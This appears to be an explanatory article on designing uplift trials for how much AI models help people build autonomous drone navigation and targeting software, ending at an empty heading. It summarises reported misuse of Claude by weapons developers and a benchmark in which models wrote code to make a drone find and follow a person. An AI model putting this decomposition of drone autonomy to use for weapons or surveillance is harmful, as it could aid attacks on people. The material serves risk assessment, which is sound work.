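# Designing an uplift assessment for autonomous drone navigation and targeting

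## What uplift means and what an autonomous drone has to do

An uplift assessment measures how much an AI model adds to what people can already do at a dangerous task. Researchers let one group use the model, give a comparable group something else, and compare the results. The task here is producing autonomy software, the programs that let a drone sense its surroundings, locate itself, plan and steer without a pilot. Surveyors, rescue teams and armies all use such programs. Since at least mid-2023, Russia and Ukraine have both put growing effort into drones that can hold a target with a camera after the radio link to the operator fails, according to the Institute for the Study of War in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are relevant because they write software, and autonomy software used to require scarce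 engineers.

### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is the difference in performance that access to an AI model makes, compared with the same people or resources without it. If p₁ is the share of participants who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed without it, then

uplift = p₁ − p₀

A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers randomly assign similar people to separate groups, called arms. The control condition is whatever the comparison group is allowed to use instead of the model. Neither p₁ nor p₀ is the score the model gets when tested alone.

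An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose researchers set two harmless tasks in a flight simulator: make a drone fly through a list of points, and make it find its position after the satellite signal stops. For each task, twenty people have the model and twenty have only a search engine and free software. The researchers also run the model alone on both tasks.

| Task | Model alone | People with the model | People without it | Uplift |
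|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly through a list of points | 95% | 19 of 20 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 points |
| Find position without satellites | 30% | 9 of 20 (45%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 35 points |

The model adds almost nothing on the list of points, although its own score makes it look far more worrying there than on the satellite task. Anyone can download free software that follows the list, and the groups are so small that a gap of one person could easily be luck. On the satellite task, the model alone fails more often than it succeeds, yet more than four times as many people finish with it as without it. People using the model also do better than the model alone, presumably because they catch some of its mistakes.

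The control condition can change the measured uplift as much as the model can. If the comparison group on the list of points had no access to the free software and only 5 of the 20 succeeded, uplift would rise from 5 percentage points to 70 with the same model.

AI companies have settled this question differently for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangers the company tests for, comes closest to a published definition of uplift. A model reaches its "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" toward known threats, relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. "Counterfactual" means measured against what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses a comparison in its threshold for novel weapons, but its example of a world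 without the new model includes the best AI models of 2023. The same model could therefore show more uplift under OpenAI's baseline, which has no modern chatbots, than under Anthropic's, which has early ones.

A score without a comparison group still has some use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to satisfy new laws, describes automated tests that OpenAI runs before release. A low score on some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, but passing them does not establish that it has. The same document treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities, known as elicitation, as a lower bound on what others may later get from it. These two positions are consistent only if the testers gave the model good tools and enough time, because a low score after poor elicitation rules out very little.

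On drones, AI developers have so far published only model scores. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports how well several models wrote flight software in simulation, and states that "we do not measure uplift directly".

### The steps of an autonomous flight

A drone on a harmless mission might have to fly to a farm, find a particular red tractor, follow it along a lane and photograph it. A person flying the drone by remote control would hardly notice that these are separate jobs. Software has to do each one separately, and some of these abilities are built into almost any drone.

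**Stay stable.** A quadcopter, the common four-rotor design, tips over within moments unless its motors constantly correct. An onboard computer runs an autopilot, the basic flight software that reads the motion sensors and adjusts the motors many times a second. Keeping the drone level is the autopilot's core work, and it also flies the drone to given points. Open-source autopilots are free to download, so nobody who builds a drone today needs an AI model for this step.

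An autonomous drone has to **know where it is**. An ordinary autopilot combines satellite positioning with a compass, a pressure sensor for height and motion sensors. This works well outdoors while the satellite signal is genuine. When the signal disappears, the autopilot can use the motion sensors to keep estimating its position for a while, but their small errors add up and the estimate drifts. A false signal can do more harm than a missing one, because software that keeps using it will fly the drone to the wrong place. Finding a drone's position when satellite signals are missing, jammed or false is called GPS-denied navigation, and a basic autopilot does not solve this problem.

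**Plan a route.** The autopilot flies from point to point in the order it receives them. A person or another program chooses the points. To avoid an obstacle that isn't on the map, such as a new crane, the drone needs a way to sense it and a program to find a path around it. Some finished commercial drones include both, but the basic autopilot just follows the route it was given.

**Recognize an object.** The drone has to pick out the tractor in a camera image that also contains a red barn, a red car and perhaps another tractor. A basic autopilot can't do this because it processes positions and angles, not images. In military practice, a person has often done this step. The machine-vision drones that the Institute for the Study of War described in June 2025 could not tell targets apart, so the operator chose them. The institute also relayed reports of a Russian drone, then in test configurations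 of two to six aircraft, that detects and selects targets without an operator's approval.

**Keep track of the target.** Following an object from one image to the next differs from recognizing it. A program can follow a patch of pixels without identifying what it shows, and lose it when the object passes behind a tree. The institute uses "machine vision" in roughly this sense, to mean that the drone stores an image of the target and stays locked on it even if the target moves. These systems performed poorly up to mid-2025. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armored vehicle, then veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had spent almost two years testing such systems called the technology "raw" and reported that it had trouble with moving targets and that cameras could not recognize a target at 500 meters.

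**Act.** The drone in the example takes a photograph. Other drones might land, lower a parcel or, in an attack, strike. The physical action is usually simple. An autopilot can trigger a camera at a preset point, but it cannot determine whether the right thing is in front of the camera, so acting well depends on the earlier steps.

An ordinary autopilot keeps the aircraft stable, finds its position while satellite signals are good, and flies a route that someone else has planned. A study that tested only these tasks would mostly measure what free software already provides. If an AI model gives substantial uplift, it is more likely to be in navigation without satellites, in recognition and tracking, and in integration, which means making separately written programs and the hardware work together on one aircraft.

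What a model could add also depends on how far armies have already automated these steps. The institute's assessment that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale is now sixteen months old, dating from June 2025. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing a handover on current Ukrainian drones, in which the operator locks the target and onboard software flies the last few hundred meters. A builder at the frontier of military practice therefore has examples to copy. An AI model might make much more difference to what a small group without an army's engineers could do.

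### Adviser, agent and pilot

An AI model can contribute in three ways. As an adviser, it answers questions from a human builder, who does the work and has to decide which answers to believe. As an agent, it writes and runs code, reads the results and tries again without a person directing each step. As a pilot, it steers the aircraft during flight by turning camera images into commands.

Uplift assessment mostly concerns the adviser and the agent. Both help produce software that keeps working after the builder disconnects from the model. A company that controls access to its model can refuse to help while somebody is building the drone, but it has no control once the drone is in the air. For the pilot role, the question is instead how well a given model flies. A large model usually runs in a data center, so a drone that depended on one for steering would need a steady radio link, and autonomy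 is supposed to remove that weakness. A smaller model could run on board. Testers could then measure it like any other flight software, and the uplift question would again be about who built the system and what help they had.

The AI under assessment is distinct from the AI on the drone. The onboard programs that recognize and track objects in flight are often narrow machine-learning systems. The Institute for the Study of War notes that machine learning for specific tasks such as image recognition or target locking can run without much processing power or memory. The model under assessment may never run on the drone; it contributes by helping someone get the onboard programs working sooner or better.

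The adviser and agent roles need different experiments. Measuring an adviser requires human participants, because the value of advice depends on what the person receiving it can do with it. An agent can attempt the same task fifty times overnight with nobody present, so it is much cheaper to study. This may be why Anthropic tested only agents in its drone simulations. The company regards the results as a floor, partly because a human partner could have corrected many of the mistakes that held the weaker models back. That is a reasonable guess, and a trial could check it. In ordinary use, a builder may also ask for advice and then let an agent write the code, so an assessment that measured each role separately could miss what they achieve together.

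### Conventional weapons in the safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the abilities they watch for and what they will do if a model acquires them. These frameworks contain little to help an assessor decide how much drone uplift is too much.

The table of thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective July 8, 2026, has two rows on chemical and biological weapons, one on AI systems that might sabotage human efforts, and one on the automation of research. "Weapons development" appears only in the research row, as an example of a sensitive field alongside energy, robotics and AI itself. To meet that row's threshold, a model must fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research under this heading, because it considers AI research easier to assess and thinks faster AI progress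 could quickly bring on the other threats. A model that helped four hobbyists build a drone that finds its own target would fall far short of this threshold.

OpenAI divides dangerous abilities into two lists. It tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement most closely, and keeps a second list for research, which includes nuclear and radiological weapons. Neither list includes conventional weapons. OpenAI's criteria for close tracking may explain why. Among other things, a risk must be severe, meaning it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be "net new", meaning the same actor could not have achieved the same result at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Drones could arguably count as net new if a small group could do cheaply what once took an army's engineers. They are much less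 likely to meet the severity threshold, because an attacker would need a great many small drones to kill thousands of people, and software would not supply them.

Severity is a weaker explanation for the omission from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Under that framework, a risk is systemic if a model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and an attack with explosive drones could conceivably reach that level. The risk categories are still cyber offense, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The section on loss of control covers conduct that would be murder or assault if a human did it, but only when a model acts on its own, not when a person uses a model to build a weapon.

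OpenAI wrote that document partly to meet the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, published in July 2025, every signatory is to assess the same four risks and look for others, so a developer may add conventional weapons but doesn't have to. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise sets misuse thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but none for conventional weapons.

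These documents change often. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its main one, the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Much of the framework's text dates back to 2023, and models are now approaching or crossing its thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No replacement had appeared by early October.

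Biological and cyber risks get far more attention than drone risks. Anthropic's (2026) version history lists a new threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in March 2025 and another revision of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the company's "Critical" cyber level for the first time, which requires stronger safeguards. Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI had already suspended many research workloads involving the model because of concern about the threshold. A high score on drone software would not trigger comparable measures under either company's framework.

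Companies still address the subject. After finding people misusing Claude for weapons work, Anthropic added automated filters to detect and block such requests. It did this outside its table of thresholds, so it has not stated what level of uplift would make the filters necessary or sufficient. For biology, OpenAI's framework specifies a novice with basic technical training as the user, the tools of 2021 as the comparison, and a known threat as the outcome. None of these frameworks specifies the equivalent for drones, so whoever designs the assessment will have to do so.

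## Deciding whose capability to measure and for what decision

"Does this AI model help people build autonomous drones?" is too loose a question for an experiment, because almost any model helps somebody with some part of the work. A trial needs a question that names the builders, the mission, the model, the alternative to the model and the decision that depends on the result. For example:

The assessment measures how much access to model X raises the share of three-person teams that finish a task within four weeks. The team members can program and have built hobby drones, but have never written navigation or vision software. They must make a simulated drone find a marked vehicle and photograph it after the satellite signal stops. Every team has $5,000, the internet and free software. If the model raises the share of teams that finish by 30 percentage points or more, its developer will delay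 the release until it has built and tested filters against weapons work.

The measured uplift can change even if only the participants change. Three robotics engineers might well finish without the model, which leaves little room for uplift. If the participants cannot program, perhaps nobody finishes with or without the model. Both trials would measure uplift near zero, because the task is too easy for the engineers and too hard for the non-programmers.

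The outcome must also fit the builder. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework pairs outcomes with builders in its risk tiers. In biology, one tier covers novices and known threats, and the next includes an expert who gets help developing a new threat. The second cyber tier concerns small organizations and the bottlenecks that keep them from attacking at scale. A drone assessment could likewise have novices try to reproduce an existing kind of autonomy and specialists try to improve on it.

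### Starting from the decision

The decision the assessment will inform comes first because it determines which version of the model to test and when. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. A six-month trial that starts on release day would finish too late to inform either decision.

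For a release decision, participants should use the model without its filters. Otherwise a low score might reflect the filters, and nobody would know how much the score depends on them. Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its trials on biological weapons, described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude.

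If the question is whether the safeguards work, the trial also needs the filtered version, so that it can measure the difference between the two. For public policy, the most relevant model may be the best open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A company's filters cannot protect a copy on somebody else's computer, so a government would have to look at other measures, such as policing or defenses against drones.

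Sometimes no trial result would change the decision. Anthropic already runs filters against weapons development, so a trial meant only to decide whether to have them would come too late. The same trial could still help decide how strict the filters should be, which matters to surveyors and rescue teams who write similar software.

### A novice, a small team and a state

Dass's *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* reports that lone attackers and small cells are increasingly trying to use commercial drones. These drones are easy to buy but carry little. For a lone novice, uplift would mean being able to complete a task they otherwise could not. It is less clear how much autonomy would add, since someone with a commercial drone can already fly it by hand. The Lowy Institute's *High-tech drones are changing warfare* adds that Ukraine's most advanced drone tactics required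 money, technical skill, infrastructure and custom software. An AI model might supply much of the software and some of the skill, but not the money or infrastructure.

A small skilled team has engineers, hardware and some money, but may lack a specialty such as computer vision. Given enough time, it might learn what it needs, so uplift would mostly mean saved time. But saved time can also determine whether the team is able to finish. If its money lasts three months, a model that cuts the work from six months to two makes the project possible.

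A state program already has engineers, test ranges and factories, so uplift would mostly mean saved labor, which could let the same staff finish more projects. Anthropic similarly says, in discussing its drone simulations, that models may give low-resource groups expertise they never had, while states gain more of the engineering and analysis they already do. It expects shortages of materials to limit both in many cases.

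| Builder | Probably lacks | Uplift would mainly mean | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Engineering skill, money | New ability | Share who finish at all |
| Small skilled team | One or two specialties | Saved time | Share who finish by a deadline |
| State program | Enough engineers for every project | Saved labor | Engineer-hours per finished project |

These profiles overlap. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes civilian engineers and volunteers who experiment at "garage" level, after which the state finances and mass-produces whatever works in battle. Help given to a small team can therefore end up being used at a state's scale. Profiles also go out of date. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* finds that terrorist use of drones stays fairly stable for long periods and then changes in bursts, so a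 profile based on past attacks could miss the next change.

### What Anthropic found on its own platform

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the most detailed public evidence about who uses an AI model for weapons software. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. People used Claude to develop weapons software in four of the cases, and for procurement or collecting intelligence in the other two. All four groups of developers already had access to the hardware and expertise in it, so none fits the profile of a lone novice.

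One of the Russian cases is closest to this subject. A small team, probably freelancers with ties to a regional university, began work in mid-May 2026 on software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets without a person's approval. The team ran its code in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic describes no test flight. It linked nine accounts to the group, but the members used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

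The cell in northern Yemen worked on rockets and missiles and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies at once, with separate copies writing code, doing research and reviewing the code. They test-fired a guided rocket and within hours were asking Claude what had gone wrong, so the test appears to have failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but the cell had already built simulation tools that run offline without Claude.

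In these cases, Claude seems to have saved time and labor for people who knew roughly what they were doing. We can't tell how much it saved, because nobody observed the same cell working without Claude. The rocket's failure doesn't settle the question either, since Claude's code may have been bad, the hardware may have failed, or the cell may have reached a launch months earlier than it otherwise would have. Anthropic's report uses "uplift" to mean an investigator's judgment of how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation. That judgment is useful intelligence, but it isn't a measured difference between groups working with and without AI.

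The company also sees only part of the work. It can read what people send to Claude but can't see what they do in their workshops, and it acknowledges that its view of the Yemen program was limited. In one of the Chinese cases, the developer also ran another model on an internal network, so not all of the AI assistance came from Claude. News coverage such as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) repeats Anthropic's account of the weapons cases without outside evidence.

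The cases are also a selective sample, because Anthropic chose the most notable of those it caught. A novice who asked a few questions and gave up would not be included, nor would anyone who escaped notice. The absence of novices is therefore weak evidence that novices gain nothing. None of the weapons cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so the cases may understate what those models could add.

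### Does it matter if novices get help?

Josh Holder, the aerospace engineer who built the benchmark DroneBench, thinks AI models can readily help non-experts develop autonomous systems, but he doubts that this is the main danger. He argues that a single drone can do only limited harm, whereas the harm from a biological weapon has almost no upper bound. He also considers the field "not that hard" because the knowledge amounts to a few hundred lines of well-documented code, and he thinks a motivated attacker could have managed it in 2022. He worries more about AI models that adjust and direct drones on their own.

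Anthropic, by contrast, holds that the expertise to write guidance and navigation software has historically been scarce and expensive, and that more groups will develop precise weapons as models remove this bottleneck.

Much of this disagreement is about p₀, the share of people who succeed without the model. If half of motivated novices would succeed anyway, even a perfect model could add only 50 percentage points, but it could add almost 100 if hardly any would. A trial can measure p₀, but neither side has yet measured it for drones.

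Holder has some evidence, since he wrote a solution to each of his benchmark's problems himself and most took him an hour or two. But he does this for a living, so his times are weak evidence of how long a beginner would need. He also predicts that simple methods will continue to dominate drone control except in target identification and vision-based guidance, which a basic autopilot doesn't handle. The Institute for the Study of War describes adding AI to drones as slow and expensive work that requires new algorithms, a lot of data and computing power, and long testing. It was writing about armies, which need drones that work on many battlefields, and a single builder with one mission needs much less. Holder is probably right about basic flight control, but his claim is much more doubtful for vision and for making all the parts work together.

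Anthropic's belief that skill is scarce could also be wrong. In 2024 the company ran a pilot in a biology laboratory with eight participants, some with Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, and everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. The tasks were basic and the group was tiny, so the pilot proved little about AI, but it suggested that hands-on knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people had assumed. A drone trial could likewise find that people without AI do better than expected.

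On limited harm, the two sides are closer than they look. When Anthropic explained why it concentrates on biology, it also contrasted a virus, which can spread far beyond its first target, with weapons that have more local effects. But a limit on each drone is not a limit on each attacker. As a rough approximation,

extra harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × h

where N is the number of drones, p₁ and p₀ are the chances that each one completes its mission with and without the model's help, and h is the harm each success does. If uplift is 35 percentage points, someone with one drone gains about a third of a successful flight. A group with 200 drones gains 70. Copying the software costs nothing, so N depends on money, hardware and people. A forum post, *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, takes this to its extreme and predicts that autonomous drones will become weapons of mass destruction, because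 today's defenses exploit the drones' dependence on pilots, radio links and satellite signals. That is a forecast, and a bold one, but it does identify the case in which Holder's argument fails.

His argument is persuasive for a lone novice with one aircraft, but much less so for a team that can afford many. A small skilled team is a good choice for assessors who can pay for only one trial. It resembles the builders that Anthropic caught, it could plausibly do more harm with better software, and civilian researchers can recruit similar people.

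### Fixing the thresholds before the trial

Before a trial, the developer and its critics should each have to state how large a difference would matter. If they wait for the results, a developer that wants to release its model will be tempted to call a 20-point difference small, and a critic will be tempted to call it large. OpenAI sets performance levels in advance for the automated tests it runs before release.

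*Project Pilot*, Anthropic and Andon Labs' study of whether AI models can make a drone find and follow a person in an office, uses a different kind of pass mark. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, first solved each part of the task with the help of coding agents. A model passes a part if it does at least as well. *Project Pilot* describes the people who set this standard as AI experts who are not full-time roboticists. This is a good way to set a pass mark for a model working alone, but an uplift trial needs thresholds for the difference in performance between two groups of people.

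An assessor needs two such thresholds. The upper one is the smallest uplift that would justify the most costly response, such as delaying a release. The lower one is the largest uplift the decision-maker is willing to ignore. Both are judgments about costs and harms and cannot be derived statistically. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the upper threshold is 30 percentage points and the lower is 10.

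Chance also affects the result, so the rule should apply to a range as well as to a single number. With n teams in each group, an approximate 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, is

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

The assessor calls uplift large only if the whole interval lies above 30, small if it lies between 10 and 30, and none if it lies below 10. "None" here means too little to matter, since no trial can establish exactly zero. With invented results for 200 teams in each group, the rule works like this:

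| Finish with the model | Finish without it | Uplift and interval | Verdict | Response agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 | 45 points (37 to 53) | Large | Delay release until filters pass a test |
| 70 | 30 | 20 points (12 to 28) | Small | Release, monitor use, test the next model |
| 32 | 30 | 1 point (−6 to 8) | None | No measures specific to drones |

For a state program, the same method would work with engineer-hours. The assessor might count saving more than half the hours as large uplift and saving less than a tenth as no uplift.

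Few sponsors would pay for 400 teams. With 20 in each group, of which 7 finish with the model and 3 without, uplift is again 20 points, but the interval runs from −6 to 46. That result is compatible with all three verdicts, so the plan should also cover an inconclusive trial. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, and Anthropic strengthened the protections on Claude Opus 4 for the same reason. Both companies were concerned with much graver harms than a single drone can do. For drones, a developer could defensibly release a model after an inconclusive trial if it controls access and can tighten the filters later. An open-weight release is harder to justify because the developer cannot take it back.

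## Dividing the mission into tasks that can be tested separately

Suppose every team in a trial attempts the complete mission, and 2 of the 20 teams with the model succeed while none without it do. That result doesn't show whether the other 18 teams with the model failed at everything or had one fault left to fix. An assessor can distinguish these cases by dividing the mission into tasks and scoring each one.

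### From a mission to a task list

To be tested separately, a task must specify what the participant's program receives, what it must produce, and how good the result has to be. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* describes a simple example, a test that Andon Labs built separately from its drone work. For each of 50 apartments, an AI agent receives about 20 photographs and produces a floor plan showing the rooms, their connections and their relative sizes. A score of 0 means the plans are no better than random ones, and 1 means they are perfect.

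That scale still lacks a pass mark. The pass mark for each task has to come from what the next task requires, because a small error in a room's size that may not matter to someone looking for a flat could put a drone into a door frame.

The point at which a task ends also affects the measured success rate. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) tests models as pilots and divides their work into commanding, approaching, tracking and searching. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, came close enough to the target in 90% of its approaches but converted only 35% into successes, because it signaled its arrival too early or never. If the test had ended when the drone got close enough, it would have recorded a 90% success rate.

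Each task on the list should be necessary, meaning that the mission fails without it, and the tasks together should be sufficient, meaning that a drone that can do all of them can complete the mission. A low score on an unnecessary task may falsely reassure people, while high scores may cause a false alarm if the list is missing a necessary task.

Before the trial, an assessor can check whether each task is necessary and whether the tasks together are sufficient. To check necessity, the assessor looks for a working drone that skips the task. To check sufficiency, the assessor connects good solutions to all the tasks, adds nothing else, and sees whether the drone completes the mission.

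### Andon Labs' five tasks

*Project Pilot* and the benchmark that grew out of it, Andon Labs' Drone-Bench (2026), are the fullest public example of this method. The mission was to use a small consumer quadcopter to find a particular person in an office and follow them. The drone cost about $100, according to OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*. Andon Labs divided the mission into five tasks.

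| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Videos of the office | A 3D model and, from it, a flat map of obstacles |
| Localize | The drone's current view, and video frames with known camera positions | The drone's position on the map |
| Navigate | The map and repeated position estimates | A route to another room, and the flight along it |
| Detect | The drone's video and a reference photo of one person's face | A box around that person in each frame |
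| Follow | The boxes from Detect | Flight commands that keep the person centered and at a steady distance |

Anthropic points out that known algorithms exist for each of these tasks. The difficulty is understanding what the mission requires, finding existing solutions, adapting them to this drone and office, and running them in real time.

Andon Labs reproduced the tasks in software so that models could attempt them many times without anyone setting up a flight. Its staff used coding agents to write a reference solution for each of the five tasks, and the real drone completed the mission using all five solutions together. That flight is good evidence that the five tasks are enough for the mission, at least in that office. It also justifies using the reference solutions as pass marks, since each was good enough for the tasks that depended on it.

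The people who set this baseline already had AI help, which makes it awkward for an uplift assessment. Anthropic argues that engineers now routinely work with such tools, so a baseline without them would be unrealistic. That makes sense for testing when a model can do the job without people. But a model that passes has matched something close to the group that has AI, and its score doesn't measure how people would do without AI.

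### What the models achieved

Andon Labs tested 15 models: eight from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and two from Google. The oldest was GPT-4o, and the newest included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had no access to the benchmark, which reduces the risk that it tuned its models to the test. Newer models generally got further on every task. The models did best at detecting and following a person, and worst at reconstructing the office and locating the drone in it.

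Fable 5 performed best. Its best runs beat the baseline on every task except Reconstruct, where its best score was about 47% of the baseline. Andon Labs then tested Fable 5's software on the full mission with the real drone. The drone detected and followed the person noticeably better than it had with the reference solution, but it could not get from one room to another, even though Fable 5 had passed Localize and Navigate as separate tasks. Errors in the reconstructed office caused errors in localization and then in navigation, and at one point the drone flew into a wall where the software had placed a doorway.

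The results also depend on whether one counts the best run or the average run. In ten simulated runs, the models reached the baseline at least once on four of the five tasks, but Fable 5's average run reached it on only three. Anthropic puts the gap at about six months, since Fable 5's average run was roughly as good as the best single runs of earlier models at the beginning of 2026.

Whether the best result or the average matters more depends on the builder. Someone who can check programs in a simulator can discard nine bad attempts and keep the good one, so the best run is a fair guide to what that person can get. A builder who cannot recognize a bad program until the drone crashes will get something closer to the average. An assessment should report both figures and the number of runs.

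Anthropic acknowledges that the conditions were easy in several ways. The drones flew slowly in one office with a limited number of people, and Andon Labs did not test them outdoors in large crowds. Anthropic still regards the results as a real signal of where model capabilities are heading, but would want more realistic and varied experiments before judging whether such a system would work in practice.

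Newer models have already beaten these scores. *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass the benchmark and did better than the AI-assisted people on all five tasks. 世界新聞網's *危險無人機？*, which is based on reporting by SFGATE, puts both Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 above 90% and describes them as almost as good as the human-written code. The two accounts don't agree on how the models compare with humans, though one may be describing best runs and the other averages. In both accounts, the best models no longer struggle with Reconstruct as they did in the summer.

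### The arithmetic of a chain

If a mission has five steps, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of completing the mission is the product of the separate chances:

P(mission) = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅

where q₁ is the chance that step 1 succeeds, and so on. Five steps at 90% give 0.9⁵, or 59%. If one of the five succeeds only half the time, the result is 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or 33%. To complete the mission nine times out of ten, the drone would need about 98% on every step.

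Uplift on the tasks can therefore differ greatly from uplift on the mission, and averaging the task results would hide the difference. A model that raises one weak step from 50% to 90% adds 40 percentage points on that task but only 26 on the mission, where success rises from 33% to 59%. A model that raises all five steps from 60% to 90% adds 30 points on each task but 51 on the mission, where success rises from 8% to 59%. If one step remains impossible, the mission's uplift is zero however much the model helps with the other four.

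The formula needs probabilities of success. The published percentages for Andon Labs' Drone-Bench compare a model's performance with the baseline, so multiplying them would not produce a success rate for the mission.

Even with the right kind of numbers, the steps of a real flight are rarely independent. Fable 5's collision with the wall is an example of an error carrying forward. The formula that allows for this is

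P(mission) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

where "P(B given A)" is the chance that step B succeeds when it has to work with what a successful step A has produced. A separate test usually gives step B a clean input from the evaluator, so it measures something else.

Suppose a program locates the drone 90% of the time on an accurate map but only 40% of the time on a map with a doorway in the wrong place. If half the maps that pass the mapping test have this flaw, localization succeeds 65% of the time. With the other four steps still at 90%, the mission succeeds 43% of the time instead of 59%. The rate drops because the mapping test's pass mark doesn't exclude maps with an error that affects a later step.

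Steps can also share a fault. A poorly calibrated camera could spoil the map, the position estimate and the detection of the person in the same flight. When failures coincide like this, multiplying the steps' success rates can underestimate how often the drone completes its mission. Suppose each of the five steps fails in a tenth of flights. The drone completes 90% of flights if all five steps fail in the same dimly lit ones, but only 50% if no two steps ever fail in the same flight.

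| Chance of success at each step | All failures fall in the same flights | Failures are independent | No two failures fall in the same flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 90% | 90% | 59% | 50% |
| Four at 90%, one at 50% | 50% | 33% | 10% |

These ranges assume that each percentage describes how the step performs during a full mission. If the percentages come from separate tests with clean inputs, the true figure could be even lower. The assessor can narrow the range only by running the whole chain, so the assessment also needs integration tests.

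### What the division gains

Scoring tasks separately can give early warning. Until the summer of 2026, the models failed the complete mission year after year, but their scores on the five tasks improved steadily. By the time Fable 5 was tested, only one task remained below the baseline. Anthropic argued that the complete mission would "suddenly be within reach" once a model could reconstruct the office well enough. An apparently sudden success would then result from the last of several gradual improvements. Astra's reported scores in September are consistent with that condition being met. Testing whether the mission is within reach requires repeated full flights, because good scores on all five tasks are compatible with a wide range of success rates on the mission.

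Simulating one task at a time also makes tests easier to repeat. After a real flight, someone has to recharge the drone, put it back at the start and perhaps repair it. A researcher can rerun a simulation without doing any of this, after changing a single condition such as the lighting.

The submitted programs are also useful evidence. In one run, Fable 5 built a rough simulation to test its code for following a person before using a submission, which caught some easy bugs. In another, it estimated the tilt of the drone's camera from a video to within four degrees. An inexperienced builder might not think of either check. An assessor who reads the programs can therefore learn what kind of help the model provides, which a pass or fail on the whole mission would not show.

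### What the division hides

Writing Andon Labs' list of tasks took engineering work. Someone had to realize that the drone would need a map and a separate way to locate itself on that map, and that a program for detecting a person could pass its results to a program for following them. The models received this breakdown before they started.

Participants in an uplift trial would also receive the list of tasks. A beginner may not know that a drone without a satellite signal needs a separate program to find its position, and a chatbot could explain this in a single reply. If the organizers give everyone the list, the trial can't measure the value of that reply. The comparison between the two groups is still fair, but it measures only how much the model helps people whose project an expert has already planned.

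The list doesn't necessarily reduce measured uplift. If a mission is so hard that nobody finishes it without the list, a model might provide substantial uplift only when people have a plan to work from.

Benchmarks for other kinds of software have the same problem. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build customer-service agents, notes that related benchmarks start with an agent whose tools and structure the designers have already chosen, and score only how well it operates. In *τ^τ-Bench*, the AI system has to build the agent and is scored on how that agent handles tasks the AI system never saw. A drone trial could similarly give teams only the mission and score their finished software in an unfamiliar simulated building.

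A larger trial could give half the teams in each arm the task list and the other half only the mission. If the model added 30 points for teams with only the mission and 10 for teams that also had the list, much of its benefit would probably come from help with planning. This design needs more participants because it has four groups instead of two. A sponsor who can afford only two groups should withhold the list, because a real builder wouldn't have it. Evaluators can still score the separate tasks afterward from the teams' programs.

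The evaluator's background also affects how they divide the mission. The challenges in Josh Holder's *DroneBench* reflect his work in aerospace. They include working out how an unfamiliar system responds and bringing it to a chosen state, writing a controller for a drone that can move and turn in every direction, and retraining a model that turns images and instructions into movements. Claude Opus 4.6 could do all three. Andon Labs' Drone-Bench starts with a different sort of problem, building a map of an office, so a model could pass Holder's DroneBench and still fail at that first step.

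### Is the five-step sequence too rigid?

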